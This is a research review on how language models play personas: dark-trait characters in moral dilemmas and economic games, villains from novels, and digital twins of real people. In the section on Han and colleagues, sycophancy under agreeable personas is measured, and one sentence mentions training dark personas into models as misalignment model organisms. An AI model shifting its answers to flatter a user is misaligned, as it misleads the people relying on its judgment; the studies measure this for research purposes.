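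Dark traits overlap in people too, but to varying degrees. In Jiao's human sample, the correlations between the four evil traits ranged from .09 (hypocrisy and slander) to .57 (cruelty and disloyalty). If Kaufman's summary is complete, only two of the four dark traits predicted norm sensitivity among Wubuli's own participants. A model that makes all four types alike is therefore inaccurate, even if Machiavellians and psychopaths are hard to tell apart.

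Jiao's results for GPT-4 suggest that merging distinct traits isn't inevitable. Cruelty reduced norm sensitivity far more than hypocrisy did (−.61 against −.13), and the difference is much too large to be chance. This roughly matches the order in people, where cruelty had the strongest link and hypocrisy the weakest. The good traits matched less well. Conscientiousness ranked first in both people and GPT-4, but tolerance, which made no difference in people, ranked second in GPT-4.

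Several things could explain why GPT-4 separated the evil traits when GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek merged the dark ones:

- Jiao's team set each trait separately, so a character could be cruel without being a hypocrite. Given only narcissism, a model may assume that the character is also callous and manipulative.
- If all of Wubuli's dark characters were at the lower limit of the scale, their scores couldn't have differed from one another. Moderately dark characters might have differed.
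- Cruelty has an obvious connection to dilemmas about harming people, and hypocrisy doesn't. GPT-4 may have responded to this connection between the words without knowing much about either kind of person.

The limit on the scale can't be the whole explanation for the similarity, because Wubuli's light characters were also alike, and their norm sensitivity wasn't near zero. The missing traits seem a more likely cause. Using the full sets of scores suggested earlier would test this.

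GPT-4's questionnaire answers are weak evidence that it does fill in missing vices. With no character to play, it scored 1.03 on cruelty, close to the minimum. Characters whose prompt set cruelty low scored 2.99, with a wide spread. Half of these characters were high in hypocrisy, half in slander and half in disloyalty, so GPT-4 probably rated many of them as fairly cruel because they were bad in other ways.

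In Li's results, GPT-3.5 treated honesty and agreeableness as almost the same trait. It chose the sacrifice 27% of the time as an honest character and 30% as an agreeable one, compared with 99% as a dishonest character and 98% as a disagreeable one. In people, the two traits had opposite associations with choosing the sacrifice. GPT-4 distinguished the traits somewhat better, at least when the character lacked them, choosing the sacrifice 97% of the time as a dishonest character and 74% as a disagreeable one. Neither model treated all traits alike, since extraversion had quite different effects.

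### Coherence

None of the three studies tested whether a character stays the same person from one dilemma to another. Li's study couldn't have, because each conversation contained only one dilemma, so no character made a second choice.

It does contain some evidence about how much characters of the same type differ. GPT-4's honest characters chose the sacrifice in 13% of cases, with a standard deviation of .33 across dilemmas. If the male, female and neutral versions always gave the same answer to a dilemma, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{.13 \times .87}$, or .34, so the three versions must have agreed on nearly every dilemma. GPT-4's choices varied with the situation, but in the same way for every honest character, so the pattern belonged to the type. The three characters differed only in gender, though, so there was little reason to expect them to disagree.

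Jiao's results are more compatible with individuality. The researchers set the four traits independently, so the squared correlations sum to the share of variation that the prompts explain. For $N$ in GPT-4's responses, that share is about 62% in the evil-trait sample and about 57% in the good-trait sample. The remaining variation has standard deviations of .39 and .36, respectively, slightly more than the total standard deviation among people.

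Some of this remainder probably comes from combinations of traits. Cruelty might matter less in a character who is already treacherous, for instance. The rest must be differences between characters with identical prompts, which could be noise or individuality. Jiao's team could test which it is by scoring each character on two halves of the dilemmas and correlating the halves among characters with the same prompt. If the correlation were zero, GPT-4 would be like the noise program described earlier. A positive correlation would suggest stable differences, although if the model's earlier answers were in its context, it might just be repeating them.

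### Thin characters and older models

Li's characters were each described in one sentence, while a person's answers reflect decades of experience. A reader who replied to Kaufman's essay argued that a human life can only be fairly compared with an artificial system that has lasting memory, long-term goals and a history of its own. This is a good objection to Kaufman's larger conclusion that moral individuality may be impossible to fake. It is weaker against the finding that models merge traits, because a short prompt is enough to specify a type, and these models got even the types wrong.

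All three studies compared models playing a character with people answering as themselves, and none tested people playing the same characters. Ordinary people asked to answer as a ruthless manipulator might also ignore every norm and make the manipulator much like a sadist. Another of Kaufman's readers pointed out that some psychological tests include scales to catch people who exaggerate their faults, and that the models' dark characters might fail them. Until researchers give the dilemmas to human role-players, they can't rule out that part of the caricature comes from the instruction to play a type rather than from a limit of language models.

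The studies also cover few models, all of them old by now. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model among them, from April 2025. Kaufman's essay doesn't specify which DeepSeek model the team used. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also compares dark personas with people, but its personas come from extra training instead of prompts, so it can't show how newer models respond to a prompt.

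The older results don't show a clear trend to extrapolate. GPT-4 followed the trait prompts more closely than GPT-3.5 on Li's questionnaires, but it exaggerated the effect of Honesty-Humility on the dilemmas more. GPT-3.5 also exaggerated the effect of extraversion, while GPT-4 matched the human difference of 15 points. Openness had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's answers and shifted GPT-4's in the wrong direction.

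## Questionnaire answers compared with conduct

When ERNIE 4.0 played cruel or kind characters, its questionnaire answers followed the prompts, but its answers to dilemmas hardly changed. The questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference, because its items are often worded like the prompt. A model told that it is kind and considerate can agree with an item about being considerate by matching the words.

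Some researchers compare a model's questionnaire answers with its conduct in three steps. They assign the model a trait in a prompt, use a questionnaire to confirm that its answers reflect the trait, and then set a task that never names the trait but on which people with more of it tend to behave differently. A model can pass the questionnaire by describing the character, but the task requires it to act as the character would.

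People's self-reports only weakly predict single acts, so even a perfect simulation would show only a modest effect in the third step. If a trait correlates at .20 with some act, which is typical of the human results so far, a persona prompt that raises the trait by two standard deviations should shift the act by only 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size reliably takes about 100 runs with the prompt and 100 without it. If a model's conduct changed as much as its questionnaire answers, the link between trait and act would be stronger in the model than it is in people.

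### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none were reasoning models. Each also did tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earned points and others lost them.
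- For social bias, it paired words for different social groups, such as typically Black or White names, with good or bad words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. Han's team compared the first rating with its accuracy and the two ratings with each other.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after reading a user's opposite opinion.

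Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When Han's team counted every association, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the predicted direction 82% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. Only Qwen3's figure was clearly above chance.

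This part of the study is weaker than it looks. Han's team ran each model 27 times, with three general-purpose prompts, three randomness settings and three repeats. None of the prompts gave the model a particular personality, so its agreeableness differed between runs mainly by chance. This is like giving one woman the same inventory 27 times and asking whether she gambles more on the days when her extraversion score is slightly higher. Han's team also found that post-training cuts the variation in a model's self-reports by 40% or more, and a trait that hardly varies can't predict much, even if it guides behaviour.

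Their second experiment is a fairer test, because it made the traits vary. They gave the models agreeable or self-controlled personas, using three styles of prompt from earlier research. With every style, the questionnaire scores moved strongly in the intended direction. If the models had behaved like people, the agreeable persona would have made them more sycophantic and the self-controlled persona would have made them more cautious with the cards. But risk-taking did not change reliably under any style. Depending on the prompt style, sycophancy either did not change or rose by up to roughly a third of a standard deviation.

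An increase of that size is about what one would expect from people, and the others are smaller than that. So the experiment shows that a persona's effect on conduct can be slight and can depend on the wording, but not that personas never affect conduct.

### Dividing forty euros

Dark personas have a much larger effect when the task is to share money. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) set the sum at €40 and let the proposer choose between an even split and one that left the responder €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer.

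Seventeen open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters played both roles in the game as characters at five levels of D, the proposed common core of the dark traits. The prompts ranged from someone who puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain, at the lowest level, to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests, at the highest. The human comparison data came from 4,166 people who had played the same game and filled in a D questionnaire.

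As proposers, the models chose the even split 91% of the time at the lowest level and 17% at the highest. People chose it 90% and 34% of the time, so the rate fell in both groups, but about a third more steeply for the models. Comparing the overall rates, 49% for the models and 81% for people, is misleading because Ferraz's team spread the characters evenly over the five levels, whereas an average of 81% implies that few of the people were near the top.

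The models' decline looks gradual partly because it averages models that switch from fair to selfish at different levels of D. Some models were always fair at low levels and always selfish at high ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which Ferraz's team tested on a smaller scale, were even more all-or-nothing. Real people with the same D score don't all make the same offer, so the models again flatten individual differences.

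As responders, the models accepted the €8 in 69% of games at the lowest level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. Five of the 17 accepted every time. But the models' justifications changed greatly between the lowest level and the highest, with the share using the word "fairness" falling from 89% to 9% and the share using "gain" rising from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models complied with the personality in their language, but their motivation did not change to match.

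That conclusion goes too far, because very different characters can make the same choice in this role. A ruthless character has good reason to take €8, since the alternative is nothing, and a fair-minded one might accept it out of goodwill. A vindictive character might reject the offer to hurt the proposer, and a fair-minded one might also reject it as unjust. We should therefore expect the reasons to change more than the choices.

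The human data don't settle the matter, because Ferraz and colleagues give contradictory accounts of them. They write in their introduction that people with high D accept unfair offers more often, but report in their results that these people reject them far more often. They also cite a meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues that found weak or inconsistent links between individual dark traits and behaviour in this game.

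The Uncostly Retaliation Game, which they also mention, would be a better test. In it, a responder can punish an unfair proposer without giving up any money, and people with high D tend to do so. A character who only wants money has no reason to punish the proposer, while a vindictive character does.

### Words that name an action

The prompt for the fairest characters contained the word "fairness", and one of the proposer's two options was an even split, so the expected choice was nearly explicit. Responders had no such hint. For five of the models, Ferraz's team also tried prompts that explained what each level of D implied for the payoffs. The responders' choices then began to follow D, and the correlation between D and acceptance went from −.29 to +.46, but their acceptance rates moved further from the human ones.

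Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested more directly how much a persona's effect depends on its wording. They built three games in which a model solves a puzzle in four stages by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. The games had the same structure but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played 1,890 sessions as ten personas. The personas were styles of learning, such as methodical or sociable, so the results may not apply to moral traits.

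The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the diamond game. These habits fit common ideas of what doctors, technicians and detectives do, and good strategy does not fully explain them. Reading more was associated with success in the computer game, but in two of the three models, talking more in the disease game and testing more in the diamond game were associated with failure.

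A large effect of the story doesn't count against a model's ability to play a character, because people also behave differently in a hospital and at a crime scene. In the equation used earlier, the story's effect is part of the situation average, $m_s$. It matters more whether each persona kept its own way of departing from that average. Wang's team trained a program to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour. It was right 31.9% of the time within a single game, but only 10.4% of the time when trained on one game and tested on another, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

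Wang and colleagues report that accuracy across games doubled to 21.0% for the five most consistent personas. But if the program had only those five to choose from, guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so there may have been no real improvement.

Some personas did stay recognisable from game to game. Wang's team measured this by subtracting each game's average from 16 measures of behaviour and correlating the remainders between games, much as Mischel and Shoda did with the children at the summer camp. The average correlation was .44 for a sociable persona that prefers learning through conversation, and −.13 for one that thinks about the big picture. Their explanation is that "conversation" corresponds to an action available in every game, while "the big picture" doesn't correspond to any. They call such links behavioural anchors.

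Part of their evidence for this is circular. They count a measure as an anchor if the persona departs from the average in the same direction in all three games, and a persona with many such measures will almost inevitably have a high correlation between games. So the finding that the number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in the correlations means little. Their wording experiment is much better evidence. When they replaced the concrete words in one consistent persona with abstract ones that kept the psychological meaning, the persona's consistency across games fell by 95%.

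Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Consistent but Biased* that traits can affect conduct even when the prompt avoids the vocabulary of the task. They simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and a chair then decided what to do. The reports on each patient were identical in every run. With no persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. With a persona written as rules of conduct, the rate was 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one.

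They also wrote versions that described only the chair's temperament and motives, and banned words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay". The avoidant chair, for instance, was described as anxious, afraid of complaints and inclined to spread responsibility as widely as possible. The autocratic version kept 57% of the effect of the rules, which works out to immediate operations in roughly 78% of runs. The avoidant version kept 76% of the effect, which works out to immediate operations in roughly 15% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which played the chair, is much newer than the models in the other studies of conduct.

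But the trait descriptions reproduced only part of each character. The autocratic chair decided quickly, but it didn't ignore warning signs or drop the backup plan. Bai's team had expected it to do both, based on the psychological research behind the persona. The avoidant chair delayed and ordered more tests, but it didn't push the decision onto the patient's family, although its description nearly said it would. The model seems to have picked up the general idea of a decisive or hesitant person but missed some of the behaviour that should go with it.

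Bai and colleagues also give an example of how a repeated stereotype can look like coherence. With the rules in place, three runs of the same case agreed completely 85% to 90% of the time for the autocratic and avoidant chairs, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona. But a chair that chooses to operate 93% of the time, regardless of the patient, will do so in all three runs about 80% of the time ($.93^3$). After correction for chance, agreement was no higher with these personas than without one.

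### Arguing over a jersey

Personality has more chances to show in a long argument than in a single decision. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used 248 conversations in which two people played a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a jersey bought online. They argued about a refund, negative reviews and an apology, and each earned points according to how much they valued what they got.

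Kwon's team then had pairs of models act out the same dispute, using GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They drew the Big Five profiles from the distribution of real people's scores, which avoids the extreme prompts of the dilemma studies. Each prompt described the character with 15 adjectives, adding "very" or "a bit" to show how strong each trait was.

None of the Big Five traits significantly predicted how many points people scored. In all three models, more agreeable characters scored fewer points. The models seem to have reproduced the common belief that nice people lose arguments, which didn't hold reliably for the people in this dispute. However, Kwon's team had made agreeable characters care more about the apology, following a pattern in the human data, and this may have contributed to the difference.

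Neuroticism was the only trait that predicted whether people accepted an offer. More neurotic people were less likely to accept, and no model reproduced this. That failure is weak evidence against the models, because the human result is fragile. Kwon and colleagues tested five traits of each speaker and each partner against three outcomes, so about one association would be significant by chance, and the evidence for the neuroticism association was only moderately strong ($p = .03$). However, neuroticism was also the best predictor of people's bargaining tactics, while extraversion and agreeableness had stronger effects on the models' tactics.

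The models were further from people in how buyers fared against sellers. Among people, buyers came out about 6 points ahead. Claude's buyers were 24 points ahead, while GPT-4o mini's sellers were 34 points ahead. A researcher should check that simulated sellers as a group behave like real sellers before testing whether a simulated neurotic seller behaves like a real one.

### Playing villains

Fiction tests a richer kind of character. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from novels, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They gave 18 versions of leading models from that year a character's profile and a scene, and told them to act the part. Other language models then looked for words, actions and thoughts that didn't fit the character, and deducted 1 to 5 points for each. A score was calculated as

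$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total deduction, $D_m$ the largest single deduction and $T$ the number of turns of dialogue.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came when characters became selfish, and malice made little further difference. Letting the models reason before answering did not help. The drop is fairly small, since four extra turns of dialogue count as much in the scoring formula as the gap between paragons and villains. Using models as judges also adds uncertainty, because a model that judges subtle villains poorly might mark a good performance as out of character.

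Yi and colleagues say that models often replace a villain's manipulation with simple aggression. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a scheming queen tries to get into the tower of a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match, with open insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the highest-scoring model on villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. If Yi and colleagues are right, the models' villains are often recognisably bad but lack the particular kind of badness that sets each one apart. Wubuli's dark characters also resembled one another in much this way.

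Characters invented by language models can also be too uniform. In *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) studied methods for populating a game or story, using GPT-4o for their main results. They generated 1,000 characters with each of two existing methods, for ten settings such as a rural town. They then showed the characters moral statements, such as that lying is wrong, and asked them ordinary questions. Nearly all agreed with the statements, and nearly all answered the questions directly. In a real town, some people would see nothing wrong with a useful lie, and some would refuse to answer a stranger's questions.

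Qraitem's team then gave each profile an explicit moral outlook or manner of responding, drawn from a prepared list. The characters began to disagree with moral statements, and to refuse or dodge questions. Characters with different manners also differed in answer length, punctuation and use of filler words, although the descriptions weren't designed to control these features. This is weak evidence that a model can fill in details that fit a character. But such details could belong to the type of character rather than the individual, since evasive people may generally give shorter answers.

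### Inability or reluctance

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. On this view, a model could play a convincing liar but has been trained not to. The autocratic surgeon's missing behaviours were mostly the dangerous ones, which fits this explanation, and Bai's team mention safety training as a possible cause. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fit. It had the highest score of any model on flawed but good characters, at 3.37, but fell to 2.56 on villains. That drop is larger than average, and Yi and colleagues describe the Claude models as known for strong safety training.

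But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 scored lower on villains than any Claude model, so the ranking doesn't simply follow a reputation for safety. The results for individual traits are also mixed. Among villains, the average penalty was higher for loyal characters (3.74) than for deceitful (3.54), manipulative (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), although only 23 of the villains were loyal. Penalties were also high for paranoid and suspicious characters, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would stop a model from playing them.

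General reluctance also can't explain why models in two studies chose wicked options too often when picking from a list. Ferraz's ruthless proposers were more selfish than people with high D, and the dishonest characters in Li's study sacrificed somebody in nearly every dilemma. If safety training holds models back, it probably does so mainly when they have to write the wicked speech themselves.

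A good villain may also be harder to write than one who only shouts. A liar has to keep track of the truth, the lie and what the listener already knows, and a hypocrite has to say one thing while doing another. A model that isn't very good at this might write the shouting villain instead, even without safety training.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking a model, as a literary critic, how the queen would try to get into the tower, and then having it play her. If it describes a clever plan but acts out a shouting match, it knows what she would do and something else is stopping it from using that knowledge. Researchers could also compare versions of the same model with and without safety training, or train a dark character into it, as Lulla's team did. Comparing finished models from different companies, as Yi's team did, can't isolate the effect of safety training,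 because those models differ in many other ways.

Qraitem's results suggest a third explanation for the cheerful townspeople, which is that a model falls back on its usual manner unless the prompt specifies another. A short description was enough to change the characters' behaviour, so neither inability nor refusal seems to be the main problem there.

### Whether human questionnaires are valid for models

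All of these comparisons assume that a questionnaire score means something when a model produces it. Sühr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and design tests specifically for AI. The objection is about validity, the evidence that a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists gather that evidence from people, for instance by checking whether those who score high on an honesty scale cheat less. The evidence doesn't automatically carry over to a system that produces answers in a different way.

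A questionnaire for people assumes that the respondent has lasting dispositions, can report them by introspection and is the same individual throughout. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026) explain in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model* that these assumptions fail for language models, whose answers depend heavily on the prompt, the randomness of sampling and their training. They therefore treat the scores as facts about how a model answers under particular conditions.

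Researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and collected more than 540,000 answers. When the prompt said only that the respondent was human, the models' average scores were lower than people's on Machiavellianism (2.81 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), slightly higher on narcissism (3.13 against 2.83) and about the same on psychopathy (2.26 against 2.16).

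The team also varied the respondent's gender, age and religion. Adding a religion lowered the dark trait scores most, while gender made hardly any difference. Among people, men tend to score higher than women on all three traits, particularly psychopathy. The models did not reproduce this well-known regularity. Kratzke and colleagues suggest that a religious persona leads the model to reproduce the religion's norms, such as self-restraint, instead of simulating a particular believer. This is plausible, but the study did not test whether the religious personas would also lie less.

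The best reply to the objection came before Sühr's paper. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models to gather the missing evidence of validity. They found that some models' scores were reliable and valid under specific kinds of prompt, with stronger evidence for larger and post-trained models. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the 2025 version also found that after a prompt changed a model's self-reported traits, those traits could predict its performance on another task.

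This is compatible with Han's results, because a questionnaire can be valid for one purpose and not for another. If a prompt makes a model describe itself as extraverted, the score might accurately predict how extraverted its writing will sound without helping to predict how many cards it will turn over. Serapio-García's team studied personality in generated text, while Han's team studied decisions that had little connection with the persona's wording.

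Serapio-García and colleagues therefore answer the claim that human questionnaires can never be valid for models well, but their evidence doesn't justify replacing a test of conduct with a questionnaire. To justify that, researchers would need to show that the scores predict a model's choices in the kind of situation they care about. Games like Wang's avoid part of the problem because they record what a model does rather than how it describes itself.

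## Simulations of particular people

When a model simulates a real person, a researcher can offer that person the same choice and compare the answers. An invented character doesn't allow this check. If a model playing a Machiavellian turns down a chance to cheat, the researcher can say only that Machiavellians usually cheat when they can. Simulating a real person is therefore the most direct test of individuality, provided the model hasn't already been given the answers it has to produce. For example, a model simulating Vera might be given her age, her job and her views on taxes, and it would pass if it correctly predicted whether she admits to a mistake at work.

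Researchers and companies call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. To build one, they usually put information about the person in the prompt, anything from a few demographic facts to hours of conversation, and tell the model to answer as that person would.

### Playing people from their profiles

In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. Its scores on a personality scale closely matched the people's own. This shows that GPT-4 can turn a profile into answers that fit it. It is little evidence that GPT-4 got anything else about these people right, because the role it was given already included information about their personalities.

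As in Liu's study of Chinese participants, the model's answers were more internally consistent than the people's, and the items fell into more distinct groups. Both properties are usually desirable in a questionnaire, but here they are probably in part a sign of missing individuality. A model that works from "conscientious" will tend to make its character both punctual and tidy, whereas a real person can be punctual but untidy, and people like that blur the boundaries between traits. Careless human answers would also produce a difference like this.

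Role-playing became less robust as the roles became more complex. Adding demographic information affected agreement for some traits but improved predictions of outcomes outside the personality scale. A Big Five profile therefore leaves out some useful facts about a person.

### Two-hour interviews

A long conversation is a much richer source of information. In 2024, 1,052 American adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours each, answered surveys and played economic games for money. About two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model each person's transcript and asked it to answer the surveys and play the games as that person. They first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5.

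Most of the questions came from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. People don't always give the same answer twice, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to agree with them more than they agree with themselves. The best-known result of the study therefore uses a ratio:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{simulation's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves two weeks later}}$$

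The original interview-based simulations scored 85% by this measure, and simulations given only a person's demographics scored about 70%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading the 85% as the share of answers the simulations got right. It also calls the test narrow, because nobody who knew the participants judged the simulations and nobody followed them over time.

Another problem with the ratio is that it gives credit for answers a simulation could get right without knowing anything about the person. The table uses the newer results, with Claude Opus 5.5. Its last column scores each simulation on a scale where 0% is equivalent to giving everyone the most common answer and 100% is equivalent to matching people's own consistency.

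| What the simulation knows | Answers that match | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

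A program with no information about individuals would thus have a normalised accuracy of 75%, which makes the 85% much less impressive. But the last column also makes the interviews look better compared with demographics. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics hardly helped, while the interview took the model half of the way. This is good evidence that the model used facts about particular people.

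Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%, so a simulation that scores 100% may still have room for improvement. Suppose Vera answers "agree" to some question four times out of five, at random. Her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time ($.8^2 + .2^2$). A simulation that always answers "agree" will match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (80/68).

Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before then. Other academics can get the survey data on request, but the interviews are not public, which limits how far outsiders can check the result.

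### Right on average, wrong about everyone

A simulation can be scored on how closely it matches each person's answers or on how well it tells people apart, and the two scores can differ a lot. Suppose five colleagues rate how wrong it is to pad an expenses claim, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and a researcher has three simulations of them. Accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to 6, the largest possible error.

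| | Real answer | Same answer for everyone | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Eve | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | .80 | .80 | .83 |
| Correlation with the real answers | | none | .22 | 1.00 |

Simulation A matches the group's average exactly and has an accuracy of .80, but it ranks the colleagues almost at random. Of the ten pairs, it puts four in the right order and three in the wrong order, and it ties the other three. Simulation B gets every answer and the group's average wrong, but it ranks all five colleagues correctly. The correlation across people clearly distinguishes the two simulations, but accuracy barely does.

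### Twins in nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used both measures in the largest test so far. The participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. An earlier test of twins built from those answers had found a normalised accuracy of 88%. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how they felt about hiring algorithms or whether they would share a piece of misinformation. GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and responded to the new questions in their place.

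| What the simulation knows | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | .629 | .001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1's own answers) | .734 | .080 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| All the earlier answers | .748 | .197 |

(GPT-4.1's own answers correlate slightly with people's because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Hundreds of answers about a person's character and reasoning raised accuracy by .002 over demographics alone, which could be chance. They did raise the correlation from .145 to .197, but that is about how well a single trait score typically predicts a single act, and it leaves 96% of the variation between people unexplained. Some of that must be noise in the human answers, though probably not much. If people's answers to one of these questions correlated at .6 across two occasions (an assumed figure), correcting for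 their inconsistency would raise .197 only to about .25.

The twins can distinguish between people quite well on some subjects, though the averages don't show this. For one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control, the correlation was .105 for twins given demographics and .555 for twins given the full record, while the accuracy hardly changed (.892 and .907).

The problem doesn't seem to be limited to one model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the participants' data. The best correlation from any of these variations was .232, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

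The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of simulations that knew only demographics (an average difference of .132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the actual people (.252). Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping, but it isn't strong evidence by itself, because even an excellent forecaster's predictions would be closer to the stereotype than to the person when answers are hard to predict. The small gain in correlation is better evidence, because an excellent forecaster's predictions would have improved more with 500 answers to draw on, unless those answers contained very little relevant information.

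The twins' answers were also biased toward the view that people are fair and can be trusted, compared with those of their human counterparts. This view resembles the faith in humanity that the Light Triad measures. Correlations were lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. Questions about moral character often have a more acceptable answer, since few people think well of lying, so twins may be least reliable on the questions that would separate an honest person from a dishonest one.

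### Correlations within a person and between people

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, partly because they calculated most of them differently. For each participant, they correlated the person's five Big Five scores with the simulation's five scores, then averaged these correlations across participants. The average was .83 for simulations that were given the participant's interview.

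A simulation can do well on this measure by reproducing what people in general are like. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation that gives everyone the average profile will correlate highly with most of them. Simulations given only demographics reached .73 on this measure, even though their typical error was as large as if they had predicted the average for everyone. The summer camp researchers avoided this problem by first subtracting the norm for each situation.

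The correlation for interview-based simulations falls from .83 to .56 when it is calculated across people, one trait at a time. A model can still learn a fair amount about somebody's personality from a conversation, although people's own scores two weeks apart correlate at .86.

The results were very different for the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share with someone, how much to entrust to them, and whether to cooperate for a common benefit. The table shows the correlations across people within each game, averaged over the five games.

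| | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Simulation with demographics | .04 |
| Simulation with the interview | .11 |
| Simulation with the interview and surveys | .11 |
| The same people two weeks later | .44 |

People's choices were only moderately stable, but the simulations predicted them far less well than that stability would allow. Correcting for the inconsistency of both the people and the simulations raises the figure for interviews from .11 to only .19. On average, none of the prompted simulations came closer to people's choices than predicting the mean for everyone did. The prompted simulations also tended to choose as a player interested only in earnings would, and more information about the person did not reduce this tendency.

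With two hours of conversation and a long survey, the model could predict quite a lot about what people would say but almost nothing about how generous or trusting they would be with real money. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act on them when incentives change, and that adding records of observed behaviour might help. This seems plausible, and it would mean that part of the failure comes from the information the model was given. A human reader of the same transcripts might then do no better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

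Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap between the two kinds of correlation in newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They used the records of the people in the Columbia dataset. Across 17 tasks, the correlations within a person were medium to large, but the correlations across people were mostly below .30 and, for about half of the tasks, no better than a random baseline.

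One task tested omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. In a scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it. The twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models with reported figures. When so few twins refuse, most people who refuse must have a twin who accepts, however much information the model has about them.

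### Virtual executives

Two studies from 2026 simulated the moral judgments of real people. For *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) collected interviews, news coverage and annual-report messages from 25 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. They used a text-analysis tool to score these texts on the five usual moral foundations (calling care "harm" and sanctity "purity"). They then used an OpenAI service to build four versions of each executive, which were based on demographic facts alone, the texts, the foundation scores combined with demographic facts, and the scores combined with the texts.

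All the virtual executives filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Those given the scores and demographic facts matched them best, with correlations between .60 and .67 with the scores for every foundation except authority (.18). Those given only the texts showed little consistent agreement with the scores. Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the model needs a psychological theory to interpret the texts and that raw text adds noise.

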